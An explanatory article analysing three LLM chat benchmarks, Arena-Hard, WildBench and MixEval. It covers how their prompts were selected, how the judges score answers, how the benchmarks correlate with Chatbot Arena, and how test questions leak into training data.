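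The researchers also published BenchBuilder, the pipeline that picked the prompts automatically. It may matter more for limiting contamination than the prompts themselves. If a program can cheaply build a good test from a log of user queries, researchers can replace a test that has leaked.

### From 200,000 prompts to 500

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 Arena prompts and removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and anything that wasn't in English. Suppose that this invented prompt was among those left:

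> My Python script loads a 6 GB file of sensor readings and runs out of memory. Rewrite it to compute hourly averages for each sensor in one pass. Some rows are out of order.

BenchBuilder computed an embedding of each prompt, shortened the embeddings and grouped prompts whose embeddings were similar. This produced about 4,000 topics, which a language model named. The sensor prompt would probably join other requests about processing large data files, while "hi" and its variants would form their own topic.

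GPT-4-Turbo then scored each prompt from 0 to 7, with one point for each quality it found. It had to explain its reasoning before deciding. The right-hand column below shows how common each quality was in a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, which the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled.

| Quality | What the prompt must do | Sensor prompt | Share of Arena prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Ask for a well-defined output | Yes | 57.3% |
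| Domain knowledge | Test knowledge of a particular field | Yes | 63.4% |
| Complexity | Have several parts or levels | Yes | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | Require working out a solution, not reciting facts | Yes | 34.9% |
| Creativity | Require a creative approach | No | 26.1% |
| Technical accuracy | Require a precise and correct answer | Yes | 39.0% |
| Real-world application | Relate to practical use | Yes | 87.9% |

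The sensor prompt scores 6. The researchers discarded every prompt that scored below 6 and every topic that averaged below 5, so this prompt passes both filters if its topic averages at least 5. In the paper's examples, greetings averaged 2.7, questions about US presidents 3.2, physics problems 5.0 and image processing 5.5.

More than 500 topics passed. The researchers chose 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each. If the sensor prompt's topic contained 40 qualifying prompts, the prompt had at most a 2.5% chance of being included in the benchmark.

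Arena-Hard takes two prompts per topic so that the most common requests don't fill the test. This gives a topic with 30 prompts the same weight as one with 3,000, so the benchmark covers many kinds of hard request but doesn't reflect how often people make them.

### Why a low price protects against leaks

Li and colleagues estimate that scoring the 200,000 prompts cost about $500, at an average of 250 tokens per prompt and $10 per million tokens. The true cost was probably a few times higher, because the estimate leaves out the scoring instructions, which are themselves longer than 250 tokens, and the explanations GPT-4-Turbo wrote. By the same calculation, scoring with the open-weight model Llama 3 70B would have cost $45. Even several thousand dollars would be far less than the cost of GPQA, a set of about 500 expert-written science questions, which was over $120,000.

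Leaked questions take time to affect scores, because somebody has to collect them, train a model on them and release it. A test that cost $120,000 has to stay in use for years, which is long enough for this to happen. Developers can retire a $500 test after a few months and build another from prompts that people typed after the latest models' training cutoffs. The old questions can then leak without affecting current scores. Testing 50 models on the new set would add about $1,000.

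This defence is incomplete even when the makers keep to the schedule. Arena had already sent each of these prompts to at least two models, so some developers could have had them before the benchmark existed.

### Measuring how well a benchmark separates models

Arena-Hard's judge, originally GPT-4-Turbo, compares every model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. For each prompt, the judge writes its own answer first and then picks one of five verdicts, ranging from the first answer being significantly better to the second being significantly better. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. The published score is the model's estimated win rate against GPT-4-0314.

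Li and colleagues proposed two measures of a benchmark's quality. One, *separability with confidence*, is the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the judgments at random 100 times, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the scores vary. Claude 3 Sonnet's interval ran from 44.5% to 49.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 39.0% to 44.0%, so Arena-Hard separates them. It can't separate GPT-4-0613 (37.9%) from Mistral Large (37.7%).

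*Agreement with confidence* measures how well the benchmark matches a trusted ranking, in this case Arena's. A pair of models counts as 1 if both rankings confidently put it in the same order, −1 if they confidently put it in opposite orders, and 0 if the benchmark can't separate it. The agreement is the average over all pairs that Arena can separate. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), LMSYS's original announcement, gives this definition. The later paper also counts a 0 for each pair that Arena can't separate, but its results can't have followed that rule. The highest possible agreement would then be 85.8%, the share of pairs that Arena separates, and the paper reports 90.9%.

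The researchers compared Arena-Hard with two older chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, on 20 models. The last row gives the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking, which is 100% when two rankings have the same order.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per model | 500 | 800 | 160 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
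| Spearman correlation with Arena | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |

Twenty models make 190 pairs, of which Arena-Hard separated 166 and MT-Bench separated 43. MT-Bench's agreement is low but about as high as it could be, because 43 is roughly 26% of the pairs that Arena separates. MT-Bench rarely contradicted the voters, but it couldn't tell most models apart, so it is unsuitable for comparing two versions of the same model. Some of Arena-Hard's advantage comes from having more prompts, since AlpacaEval also separates most pairs.

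### Selected prompts against random ones

A fairer test of BenchBuilder compares its prompts with random ones from the same source. Li and colleagues did this with two random sets of 500 Arena prompts, judging each pair of answers in only one order. They also ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 queries from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million chatbot conversations. It found 185 good topics, and they took two prompts from each of the best 125.

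| Prompts | Separability | Agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 500 selected | 80.5% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| Arena, 500 random (two sets) | 74.7%, 76.3% | 57.5%, 66.1% | 64.7%, 72.5% |
| WildChat, 250 selected | 86.7% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| WildChat, 250 random | 75.6% | 36.4% | 45.5% |

On Arena's prompts, selection raised separability by only four to six points but agreement by 18 to 27. The random prompts separated about three-quarters of the model pairs, so they must have produced a confident but wrong order for some of them. Hard prompts predicted Arena's overall ranking better than ordinary prompts did, which is odd because that ranking comes mostly from votes on ordinary prompts. One plausible reason is that both models answer an easy prompt adequately, which leaves the judge to choose by length or formatting.

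The WildChat results are good evidence that the pipeline doesn't depend on Arena's particular users. The WildChat version protects against contamination less well than the original, since anyone could already download the conversations it came from.

### Where the 98.6% comes from

The paper's abstract advertises a 98.6% correlation with human preferences, although its main comparison gives 93.2%. Both are correct, but they compare different rankings.

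| Arena ranking used for comparison | Arena-Hard scores | Spearman correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | Unadjusted | 93.2% | 90.9% |
| Hard English prompts | Unadjusted | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Hard English prompts, adjusted for style | Unadjusted | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Hard English prompts, adjusted for style | Adjusted for style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The figure rose from 93.2% to 98.6% when the researchers used only Arena's votes on hard prompts and adjusted both rankings for the length and formatting of answers. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) shows prompts labelled with the same qualities that BenchBuilder uses, so the first change makes Arena's ranking more like the benchmark. That comparison is sensible for testing whether the judge can stand in for human voters on this kind of prompt. The 93.2% figure is the relevant one for learning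 which models Arena's visitors prefer overall.

For 20 models, a correlation of 93.2% means a model is typically about two places away from its position on Arena, and 98.6% means about one. The models ranged from Vicuna 33B, with a win rate of 8.6%, to GPT-4 Turbo, with 82.6%. Models that far apart are much easier to rank than the handful at the top.

### What selection leaves out

Since a prompt needs six of the seven qualities, it can lack only one. A request for a wedding speech may be specific, complicated and creative, but it requires neither technical accuracy nor systematic problem-solving, so it scores 5 at most. A programming task can easily have all seven. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their list may favour technical subjects. The effect is extreme in Arena-Hard's second version, where all 500 hard prompts are about coding (253) or mathematics (247), according to Yorke's *Behind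 Aggregate Scores* (2026). By comparison, about 30% of prompts on Arena are about programming.

GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 17.9% of Arena prompts a score of 6 or more. Arena-Hard may be a poor guide for a company choosing a model to answer customers' emails, because the filter removes most of the everyday requests that resemble those emails.

The selection also depends on the model that scores the prompts. To check GPT-4-Turbo's labels, Li and colleagues compared them with the majority vote of three other language models on 200 prompts, and found 85.6% agreement. No people labelled prompts in this check. They also rebuilt the benchmark with Llama 3 70B as the scorer. On ten models, the rebuilt benchmark's agreement with Arena was 86.0%, compared with 88.4% for the original and 56% to 58% for random prompts. BenchBuilder evidently doesn't need GPT-4-Turbo to produce a useful test. But the two scorers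 may have picked quite different prompts, and this comparison wouldn't reveal a bias they share.

### What the judge prefers

Any favouritism by the GPT-4 judge towards OpenAI's models was probably slight. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, OpenAI's models ranked 0.6 places higher on average than in the human ranking and Anthropic's ranked 0.8 places lower, which are small shifts across nine models. When LMSYS used Claude 3 Opus as the judge instead, Claude 3 Opus's own score rose from 60.4% to 71.8%, but the score of Yi-34B, an unrelated model, rose more, from 23.1% to 46.6%. The Claude judge also still ranked one version of GPT-4 above itself. Much of the difference between the two judges' scores seems to be due to leniency, as Claude often treated errors in code and mathematics as minor.

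The judge's bias toward certain styles matters more. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5% to 53.5%. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the same instruction slightly lowered its score, from 41.7% to 39.8%. The adjustment may go too far, though, since telling the model to use as much formatting as possible lowered its adjusted score by nearly seven points.

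Adjusting for length and formatting also can't fix a judge that rates answers as more correct because they are polished. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments on Arena-Hard and found that its ratings for style largely rose and fell with its ratings for correctness and completeness. The ratings don't show whether better answers are also better presented or whether good presentation leads the judge to rate an answer as more correct.

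Individual verdicts are also unstable. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 as the judge several times on the same answers, with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero. Between runs, the result (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Even so, three identical runs ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Unstable verdicts make contamination harder to detect, because a surprising win on one prompt may come from variation between runs and is poor evidence that the model had seen that prompt.

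### What happened after publication

The April 2024 announcement linked to all 500 prompts. Its comparison table listed Arena-Hard's freshness as "Frequent Updates" and that of MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as "Static". The announcement ended with a promise of "frequent new benchmarks", and it is still on Arena's website with that promise unchanged.

One new version followed in April 2025, with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, which partly make up for the technical bias. The data last changed on 1 May 2025, according to LMArena's download page, *Arena-Hard-Auto*. Researchers were still using version 2 in October 2026. By 2025, even Arena was calling Arena-Hard a static benchmark, in its reply to the experiment in which training on Arena data doubled a model's score.

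The main obstacle was likely that every new version makes old scores obsolete; it can't have been money. *JudgeArena* (2026), which describes software for running several such benchmarks, reports that version 2 changed the prompts, the baseline model and the judge.

| | Version 0.1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 hard | 500 hard, 250 creative writing |
| Opponent | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
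| Judge | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

The open-weight model Athene-70B scored 77.6% on Arena-Hard version 0.1. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that its successor, Athene-V2-Chat, scored 14.3% on version 2's hard prompts. These two scores don't show whether the newer model was an improvement, so a developer who wants to show progress has good reason to keep using the old test.

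Developers and researchers have kept using version 2. The report on the Chinese model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) includes it among the general benchmarks, and *RSI Arena* (2026) used it in October to score models trained by AI agents. By then the prompts had been public for nearly 18 months, whereas version 0.1 was replaced after a year.

Both versions of Arena-Hard now also exist in 23 languages under the name m-Arena-Hard. A translated prompt shares almost no n-grams with the English one, so a simple overlap filter will miss it. NVIDIA (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, found benchmark prompts in seven other languages in collections meant for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from people's preferences between answers. In one case, the distance in a puzzle had changed from 500 metres to 50. NVIDIA removed these prompts with a method that combines text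 overlap, embeddings and a language model's judgment. But Arena-Hard wasn't among the 30 benchmarks it checked, so copies of Arena-Hard's prompts could have stayed in the data.

The lack of an answer key only partly protects Arena-Hard from contamination. LMArena's page also links to a viewer where anyone can read the judge's verdicts on different models' answers. A developer could train on the winning answers, or on new answers to the same 500 prompts written by a stronger model. It isn't known whether anyone has done this, or how much it would raise a score.

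## WildBench: keeping chat-log tasks out of a public dataset

Arena publishes only part of the log that Arena-Hard came from. WildBench is a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. It draws on WildChat, a log that Ai2 collected for publication. Anyone can train a model on a public log, which makes it a risky source of test questions. The WildBench team therefore arranged for the WildChat team to leave the conversations chosen for the benchmark out of the public version.

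### Free chats in exchange for the transcripts

From April 2023 to April 2024, Ai2 ran two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a service that hosts small web applications. One used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other used GPT-4, both through OpenAI's API. Visitors could use them for free without an account. In exchange, they explicitly agreed to let Ai2 collect their conversations and publish them without identifying details. Ai2 collected a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns.

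The offer affected who came and what they asked. Ai2 warns that the chatbots mostly attracted developers and others connected to IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration. People with confidential work to discuss had good reason to stay away. But the chatbots had no voting or ranking, so their visitors had less reason than Arena's visitors to send trick questions.

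### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, reduced the log in six steps:

1. They removed queries of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens, conversations of more than five turns, toxic conversations and anything that wasn't in English.
2. They compared text embeddings of the queries and discarded those with a cosine similarity above 0.9, a threshold they chose by reading examples.
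3. They kept only the last conversation from each device.
4. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rated each task's difficulty on a five-point scale. A task was out only if all three rated it "easy" or "very easy".
5. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, keeping the mix of categories close to WildChat's.
6. Human reviewers, helped by GPT-4-Turbo's summaries of what each user wanted, removed tasks that made no sense. This left 1,024.

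The ten-token minimum removes greetings, which made up 3% of the WildChat conversations sampled in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). The limit of one conversation per device stops a few heavy users from supplying most of the test's tasks.

WildBench's difficulty filter is much looser than Arena-Hard's. A request for a wedding speech can't get the six points that Arena-Hard requires, but it stays in WildBench's pool if even one of the three models rates it moderately hard. By Lin and colleagues' count, over 57% of Arena-Hard's prompts are about coding or debugging, while WildBench spreads its tasks more evenly over 12 categories, including creative writing, planning and advice. Lin and colleagues call this distribution natural, which is fair for the subjects but not for the difficulty, because the filter removed the easy requests.

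WildBench's queries are also longer, averaging 979 characters compared with 406 for Arena-Hard. More than a fifth of the tasks have several turns. In these, the model receives a conversation prefix, which is the real conversation up to and including a user's message, and writes the next reply. In an example on a poster by Lin and colleagues, a user wants a spreadsheet formula that finds the last matching value in a column. The chatbot's formula doesn't work, and its second attempt repeats it. The user then asks for an alternative, and the model being tested has to reply.

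### Who trains on WildChat

Leaving the tasks out of WildChat matters because many researchers train on it. Ai2 itself fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on WildChat to make WildLlama. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used WildChat as its only source of instructions for training two seven-billion-parameter Qwen models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used 80% of the dataset for training and the rest for evaluation.

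*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on a set of WildChat prompts and tested them on WildBench. If WildBench's tasks had not been withheld from the public WildChat dataset, the models could have trained on the test questions. But the training prompts and test questions still come from the same chatbots and the same kind of user, so a higher score could partly reflect overfitting to that distribution. Singh and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained on Arena's data and tested on Arena-Hard.

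Permission to train on these conversations depends on both Ai2's and OpenAI's rules, because Ai2 published the log and OpenAI's models generated the replies. The licence for the later release, WildChat-4.8M, allows reuse with attribution, but it covers Ai2's rights in the data and doesn't settle what OpenAI allows people to do with its models' replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* avoided the question by keeping only the users' messages and generating new replies with Llama 3.1 8B.

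OpenAI had received every conversation before Ai2 published anything, but only through its API, and its stated policy was not to train on API data. Anthropic also received the tasks when its models rated their difficulty.

### What the withholding protects

Withholding the test tasks from WildChat keeps developers who download the dataset from getting the test questions along with GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's answers. But close copies of those questions may still be in the public dataset, because Lin and colleagues describe withholding only the tasks they sampled. They discarded queries that were too similar to others, or that came from a device with a later conversation, but this removed them from the pool of possible test questions, not necessarily from WildChat. If someone asked for the same essay on Monday and again on Tuesday, Tuesday's request could be in the test and Monday's in the public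 dataset.

A bigger limitation is that Ai2 has published WildBench. The paper mentions a public validation set and a subset of WildChat that will never be released. But outside researchers routinely run all 1,024 tasks, so any private subset must be separate from the benchmark they use, and the paper reports no separate scores for it. Ai2's *WildBench* collection on Hugging Face also includes 62,500 model outputs, about 61 per task. The grading criteria are available too, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports how many of them its models' answers met.

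A model trained since mid-2024 could therefore have seen the questions, the criteria and dozens of answers even if its developer never used WildChat. Withholding the tasks from WildChat doesn't stop a careless or dishonest developer from training on them, but it does make accidental contamination easier to avoid, because a careful developer can exclude one clearly labelled dataset instead of searching a million conversations for 1,024 of them.

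The private reserve would be more useful as a check for leaks. Ai2 could test old and new models on both the public tasks and a comparable set from the reserve. If newer models did better on the public tasks than on the private ones and older models didn't, contamination would be the likely cause.

### Grading an essay about the G20

In one WildBench task, a user asked for an essay of over 1,200 words on the G20 summit's effect on the global economy, trade, development and the role of young people. The essay had to be beautiful, poetic and full of factual data, and it had to refer to ancient Indian history. Because no answer key could cover such a request, WildBench gives each task a checklist (its version of a rubric) of five to ten questions. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the questions, and people reviewed them. Six of the questions for this task appear below in shortened form,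 with results for an invented essay.

| Checklist question | Invented essay |
|---|---|
| Is it over 1,200 words? | Yes, 1,300 |
| Is the language poetic, with a wide vocabulary? | Yes |
| Does it include a significant amount of data? | No, only two figures |
| Does it discuss the role of young people? | Yes |
| Does it refer to ancient Indian history? | Yes |
| Is the structure clear and logical? | Yes |

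For the metric called WB-Score, GPT-4-Turbo reads the request, the checklist and the essay, describes the essay's strengths and weaknesses, and gives it a mark from 1 to 10. The instructions tell it not to limit itself to the checklist, so there is no formula for turning the answers into a mark. A 7 or 8 means that the response is good but could be improved. If the judge gives this essay a 7, the rescaled score is

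$$S' = (S-5)\times 2 = (7-5)\times 2 = 4 .$$

A borderline acceptable answer, with a mark of 5, scores zero. The leaderboard evidently then multiplies the rescaled average by ten, so GPT-4o's score of 65.3 corresponds to an average mark of about 8.3. Lin and colleagues say rescaling helps differentiate the models, but it increases the random variation in the marks as much as the real differences.

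The checklist makes a verdict easier to inspect, but the verdict can still be wrong. This checklist covers whether the essay contains data, but not whether the data are true. An essay with invented trade figures would meet that requirement, and would lose marks only if the judge knew enough to recognize that the figures were false.

The other metric, WB-Reward, compares the essay with those of three baseline models of different strengths. A model gets 1 point for a much better answer, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, and the same amounts below zero for worse answers. Suppose that the essay is slightly worse than GPT-4-Turbo's, slightly better than Claude 3 Haiku's and much better than Llama 2 70B's. Its reward is

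$$\frac{-0.5 + 0.5 + 1}{3} \approx 0.33 .$$

Using three baselines helps separate models at both ends of the ranking. The weak models Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B score 16 points apart (on a scale from −100 to 100) when compared with GPT-4-Turbo, because both lose heavily, but 33 points apart when compared with Llama 2 70B.

WB-Reward also offsets the judge's preference for long answers by turning a slight win into a tie when the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. A threshold of 500 characters worked best in the paper's tests. If the invented essay is 700 characters longer than Haiku's, its slight win becomes a tie and its reward falls to about 0.17.

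The G20 task shows a flaw in this rule. If two essays are of similar quality but one has 1,150 words and the other 1,250, only the second meets the user's length requirement, and the judge might rate it slightly better for that reason. But the extra hundred words come to roughly 600 characters, so the rule turns the win into a tie. The rule also doesn't change the result when the judge rates a long answer much better, even if it does so because of the length.

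### Agreement with Arena

Lin and colleagues checked both metrics against Arena's ratings for hard English prompts in May 2024. The Pearson correlation in the table is 1 when two sets of scores lie exactly on a straight line.

| | Pearson, top 6 models | Pearson, all 14 models | Spearman, all 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, without the length rule | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
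| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |

The abstract's figures of 0.98 for WB-Reward, 0.95 for WB-Score and 0.91 for Arena-Hard cover only six models. The authors argue that the top of the ranking matters most because future models will compete there. But the six models, listed on Ai2's *WildBench* project page, include Llama 3 8B, which was not a leading model even then. On all 14 models, WB-Reward still does best, but WB-Score is worse than Arena-Hard at ranking them.

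Among the top six models, WB-Score correlates better than Arena-Hard with Arena's ratings only if Llama 3 70B is included. Arena's voters rated that model above Claude 3 Sonnet, but Arena-Hard put it below. Without it, the scores in the paper give a correlation of 0.97 for Arena-Hard, 0.95 for WB-Score and 0.99 for WB-Reward. WB-Reward therefore leads even without Llama 3 70B, though five or six models are too few to distinguish such high correlations with any confidence.

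The benefit of the checklists is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues report that removing them lowered WB-Score's Pearson correlation for all models from 0.925 to 0.905, but their main comparison gives 0.940 for the version with checklists. They chose the length rule's 500-character threshold because it agreed best with the human ratings, so that agreement isn't independent evidence for the rule. The rule barely mattered for the top six models, where WB-Reward's correlation is 0.984 with or without it.

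High agreement with Arena is good evidence that the judge can rank models roughly as Arena's voters would. This is useful because WB-Score takes ten minutes and costs about $5 per model. But it doesn't establish that higher-ranked models' answers are more accurate, because the judge and the voters could both favor the same polished but incorrect answers.

The correlation with Arena also isn't evidence that WildBench is free of contamination today. All 14 models used to measure it came out before Ai2 published the current tasks in May 2024, so they couldn't have learned the tasks from the published benchmark. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* still cites a strong correlation with Arena as a reason to treat WildBench as a proxy for performance in real use. The correlation is weak support for that, because later models could have trained on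 the tasks.

The note *WB-Elo Computation* describes a later rating that starts each model at its Arena score, if it has one, and then adjusts it using WildBench results. Some of this rating's agreement with Arena is therefore built in, which makes comparing the two less informative.

The cases where WildBench and other automatic tests rank models differently may be more revealing. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B fine-tuned with a method called SimPO scored 44.7%, well above the much larger Llama 3 70B at 34.4%. On WildBench, the larger model led with a reward of 21, against 14 for the fine-tuned model. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its grading instructions. Fine-tuning did raise the 8B model's WildBench reward from −14.6 to 14, but AlpacaEval's easier questions exaggerated the improvement.

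### No third version

WildBench's updates stopped after version 2, although the paper calls it a dynamic benchmark with regular updates. Version 1 came out in March 2024 and version 2 two months later. In March 2026, Ai2's leaderboard was still labelled V2, and the published model outputs had last changed on 1 August 2024. In November 2025, the project page still listed Gemma 2 and Qwen2 72B, both from mid-2024, as waiting to be tested.

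A shortage of new conversations can't fully explain this. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, describes the larger WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025. The later data have huge spikes in daily traffic, so the researchers used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that wasn't real conversation. Even with that cutoff, at least three months of chats were newer than anything in version 2.

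WildBench has become a static benchmark, used mainly to measure the effects of new training methods. *SPARD* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method, uses it as one of its chat tests. WildBench is also one of the standard benchmarks in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a software framework for testing models. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards have accepted no new evaluations since 1 June 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WildBench* page lists results for 71 models and marks the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that scores haven't yet clustered near the maximum.

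Contamination is less of a problem when researchers compare a model before and after extra training than when they rank different developers' models, because any tasks that leaked in pretraining should raise both the before and after scores. Contamination can still skew the comparison if the extra training uses WildChat.

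## MixEval: matching real queries to academic test questions

Arena-Hard and WildBench give models real user requests and use an LLM judge to grade the responses. MixEval, released in June 2024, instead uses real queries only to choose questions from older academic tests, so that responses can be graded against an answer key. The models being tested never see the queries.

### From web pages to answer keys

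Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, looked for queries in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is also a common source of training data. They built the test in four steps:

1. Vicuna 33B, an open-weight model, picked about 20,000 likely queries out of part of the archive. GPT-4 labelled each one as a query or not, and the researchers trained Vicuna on the labels.
2. The trained Vicuna found two million queries in the whole archive. On the researchers' own test sets, it caught over 99% of the queries, and over 98% of the passages it flagged really were queries.
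3. GPT-4 Turbo removed the remaining mistakes and any queries that involved images or other media.
4. For each query in a sample, the researchers compared its text embedding with those of the questions in 18 public benchmarks. They took the most similar question, along with its answer.

MixEval has 4,000 questions. About 31% come from TriviaQA, 21% from MMLU and 12% from DROP, a reading comprehension test. The rest cover common sense, science, mathematics, programming and other subjects.

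The researchers haven't released the web queries, so the query in this example is invented. The question it might match comes from MMLU and appears in MixEval.

| | |
|---|---|
| Invented web query | My aunt says Elizabeth Taylor had eight husbands and my mum says seven. Who's right? |
| Matched question | How many men has actress Elizabeth Taylor been divorced from? |
| Options | Five, six, seven, eight |
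| Answer key | Seven |

The match makes grading quick and cheap. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads each reply, but only to find which option the model chose or, for questions without options, to score how well a short answer matches the key. It doesn't need to know anything about Elizabeth Taylor. Ni and colleagues estimate that testing GPT-3.5 Turbo costs $2.30 on MixEval, $9.40 on MMLU and $25.30 on Arena-Hard. Getting enough votes on Arena would cost about $2,900 if each voter received five cents. (The abstract's claim that MixEval costs 6% as much as MMLU is true only of MixEval-Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult questions. The full test costs about a quarter as much.)

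But the matched question doesn't settle the family's argument. Taylor married eight times but had seven husbands, because she married Richard Burton twice, and a good reply would explain this. MixEval instead uses a multiple-choice question about divorces. Its answer key, "seven", is also doubtful. One husband, Mike Todd, died while married to Taylor, so she divorced six men. As Ni and colleagues point out, "seven" is right only if a death counts as a divorce. Two of the models they tested answered "six", and MixEval marked both wrong.

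MixEval-Hard may contain more such errors because the researchers chose its questions using a difficulty score that rises whenever a model gets a question wrong, and rises most when the model is strong. A question with a wrong answer key therefore looks very difficult. They also limited how far the subset's topics could drift from the full test's, but that doesn't remove questions with wrong keys. However, they found few errors in the wrong answers they examined.

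Some requests have no real counterpart in the 18 benchmarks, but the method still matches each one to the most similar question, subject only to a limit on the length of any accompanying passage. It might match a request to soften an email to a landlord with a question about property law. Multiple-choice questions are also easy to recognise as a test, which may change how a model behaves.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OmniBench* that closed formats are too far from what people ask. Most of their 1,267 Chinese-language items are open-ended questions that people posted on sites such as Baidu and Zhihu. They excluded coding and creative writing. To grade the answers, they had Claude 3.7 merge several models' replies into a standard answer, which they turned into a checklist. Any error those models share could therefore end up in the checklist. Keeping users' original wording thus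 brings back the problems with judges that MixEval avoids.

### Resampling old questions

Ni and colleagues intended MixEval to be a live benchmark. To make a new version, a program draws another sample from the two million queries and repeats the matching, which takes less than a minute. The researchers made five versions this way and report that 85% of the questions were unique. When they ran five models on each version, a model's score typically varied by only 0.36 points from one version to another.

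That 85% is easy to misread. It is the share of all the questions in two versions combined that appear in only one of them. If each version has 4,000 different questions and the two share $k$, then

$$\frac{8000-2k}{8000-k} = 0.8505,$$

which gives $k \approx 1040$. So about 26% of the questions in any version also appear in any other.

The larger problem is that the remaining 74% are old too. The model in the earlier example answers 60% of new questions correctly and 95% of leaked ones. The table shows its expected score if its training data contained either one version of MixEval or the whole pool of 18 benchmarks.

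| What leaked | Score on the current version | After resampling | With newly written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current version | 95% | 69% | 60% |
| The whole pool | 95% | 95% | 60% |

Resampling removes most of the gain from training on one version of MixEval. But it doesn't protect against a leak of the whole pool, which is more likely because all 18 benchmarks were public before MixEval existed. One of them, a set of Python exercises called MBPP, turned up in reworded form in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Stable scores across versions don't rule out such a leak, because one spread evenly across the pool would raise a model's score by about the same amount in every version.

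The researchers proposed two other kinds of update. Collecting newer web queries would keep the mix of subjects current, but models would still be answering the same benchmark questions. Adding new benchmarks to the pool would help only until their questions and answers also reached training data. The researchers also keep the web queries secret so that developers can't predict the next version, but this doesn't help if a developer has trained on the whole pool.

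### Why academic tests disagree with Arena

MixEval is useful for comparing real-query tests with static academic ones because it changes which questions are selected, but not the questions themselves or how they are graded. The table gives the Spearman correlations Ni and colleagues reported between each test and Arena's ranking in spring 2024. All these tests have answer keys.

| Test | Questions | Correlation with Arena |
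|---|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | Difficult quarter of MixEval | 0.96 |
| MixEval | Academic questions matched to web queries | 0.93 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 0.85 |
| MMLU | Exam-style questions in 57 subjects | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 0.58 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.50 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions from Google searches | 0.37 |
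| MBPP | Short Python exercises | 0.28 |

MixEval-Hard agrees with Arena better than any other benchmark, but MixEval does not, although the paper claims this for both. In the paper's own chart, AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench each have a correlation of 0.95 with Arena, compared with 0.93 for MixEval. MT-Bench, which uses an LLM judge, has a correlation of 0.80, slightly below MMLU's.

An academic test might rank models differently from Arena because some models have seen its questions, because it sets different tasks, or because it grades with an answer key instead of human votes. Contamination was probably a minor cause in this comparison. MixEval's questions were just as public as MMLU's, and some came from MMLU, yet MixEval's ranking was closer to Arena's. Grading was probably a minor cause too, since MixEval and MMLU both use answer keys.

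MixEval's agreement with Arena depends on which individual questions it takes from each benchmark. Ni and colleagues tested this with a control version that took as many questions from each benchmark as MixEval does, but picked them at random. The control agreed with Arena much less than MixEval did, and hardly more than a version with equal numbers of questions from every benchmark.

It isn't clear what makes the matched questions better. Topic can't be the whole explanation, because ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge cover similar topics and differ by 0.27. The researchers suspect that difficulty matters too. People typed BoolQ's questions into Google, and their topics resemble those of the web queries, but BoolQ agrees with Arena less than almost any other test in the table. Using real queries evidently doesn't make a test agree with people's preferences if the answers are all yes or no.

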